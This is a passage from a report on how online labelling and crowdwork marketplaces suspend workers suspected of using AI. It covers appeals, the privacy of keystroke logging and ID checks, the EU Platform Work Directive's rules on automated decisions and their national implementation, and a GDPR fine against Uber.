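A suspended worker has to persuade the marketplace itself to restore the account. Some platform workers who have tried say they got no answer or were told that nothing could be done. Others got their accounts back, but not the income they had lost in the meantime. An MTurk worker wrote in Tech Workers Coalition's *issue 5* (2021) that even independent contractors "deserve human transparency", including the reasons for rejections and suspensions.

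Workers cannot easily contest a flag without knowing what triggered it. A worker who learns that a typing test flagged them can explain that they use dictation. But marketplaces have a reason to be vague, because the same information would help a cheat build a better agent. They could instead let the worker prove themselves again, for example by repeating a short task on a video call. This takes staff time, but it is worthwhile if most of a marketplace's flags are false.

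Marketplaces could also publish how many suspensions they reverse. This would give outsiders a minimum count of mistaken suspensions, which a test on a few hundred volunteers can't provide.

### Privacy

The records that lead to false flags also intrude on honest workers' privacy. In their 2023 summarising study, Veselovsky and colleagues logged keystrokes without announcing it. According to The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources*, the researchers acknowledged that this raised ethical concerns and would be difficult to justify on a larger scale. A full log includes deleted text, which might concern a worker's health or their boss, and typing rhythm may also help to identify the worker.

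Storing only counts would protect privacy but make appeals harder. A full log can show that an answer was written sentence by sentence, with corrections, which is good evidence that a person composed it. As a compromise, marketplaces could keep full logs for a few weeks, until the appeal period ends, and then delete everything except the counts.

Identity checks create a different risk, because a marketplace or its supplier could leak a worker's passport photo and video selfie. Replacing the passport would not fully fix this, since the worker can't change their face. Some honest people may also fail the checks because they lack the right papers or have a phone number or payment account in another country.

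Marketplaces argue that cheats hurt honest workers too, by taking places in paid studies and by supplying bad data that may lead requesters to leave or pay less. Identity checks also stop people from selling their accounts, and the reputations attached to them, to someone else. This is a strong argument for checking identity when a worker joins, but a weaker one for recording every keystroke of somebody who has worked honestly for years.

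### What European law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) deals with several of these problems. It covers work done in the EU, whether online or in a particular location, even if the platform is based elsewhere. Its preamble mentions "microwork or crowdwork platforms" and gives tagging as an example. The directive excludes sites that only advertise jobs, but it probably covers Prolific, which matches workers to tasks, handles payment and monitors accounts by software. Prolific's workers in France would then have these rights, while its workers in Kenya would not.

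The rule that has drawn the most attention presumes people to be employees if a platform directs and controls their work. It may not help many labellers, because they choose their own tasks and hours. The rules on automated management also cover the self-employed, although some who count as business users under another EU law do not have the right to be given reasons for a decision or to have it reviewed.

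Under these rules, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation. The directive doesn't specify whether a platform infringes those rights when it honestly but wrongly concludes that a worker used AI, so national courts may have to decide.

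The rules are less clear for rejected work. The platform must also give written reasons when it uses software to help decide not to pay for work. On a marketplace, however, the requester usually makes that decision, sometimes after seeing the marketplace's own AI-detection rating. If national laws treat the decision as the requester's alone, workers could have much weaker rights against rejections than against the suspensions they lead to.

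The directive allows a platform to compare a worker's selfie with their ID if other data protection law permits it. It bans searching for a face in a database of many people's faces. A marketplace therefore can't use such a search to find one person behind 20 accounts, although it would be effective. The preamble does support reliable identity checks, because people who deliver food also rent out their accounts.

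The directive's preamble lists keystrokes as an example of data about a person's physical or behavioural traits. The directive forbids some uses of this data, such as inferring a worker's emotional state or disability, but doesn't ban recording keystrokes. A marketplace couldn't use typing patterns to identify disabled workers and exempt them from a check, so it would probably have to let workers ask for an exemption. It also can't rely on a worker's consent as its legal basis for processing such data because, according to the preamble, workers often have no real choice.

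Platforms must also tell workers what they monitor and the main factors in their automated decisions. This could conflict with keeping checks secret. A marketplace might comply by disclosing that it analyses typing and mouse movements without publishing the exact thresholds, but the directive doesn't specify how much detail is enough. Every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. They could use that evaluation to check whether a detector is more likely to flag people who dictate or write in a second language.

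Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Szabová (2026) expected in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that the main Czech provisions would take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

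Workers in those countries still have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million under it for automatically deactivating drivers, some on suspicion of fraud. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber said it would appeal.

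A marketplace that lets software ban suspected AI users without human review runs the same legal risk. It could try to avoid the GDPR's restriction by having an employee click to approve each ban. The directive makes this harder because it requires reviewers to have the training and authority to overrule the software, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. Fines for breaking the directive's rules on automated management can reach the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.
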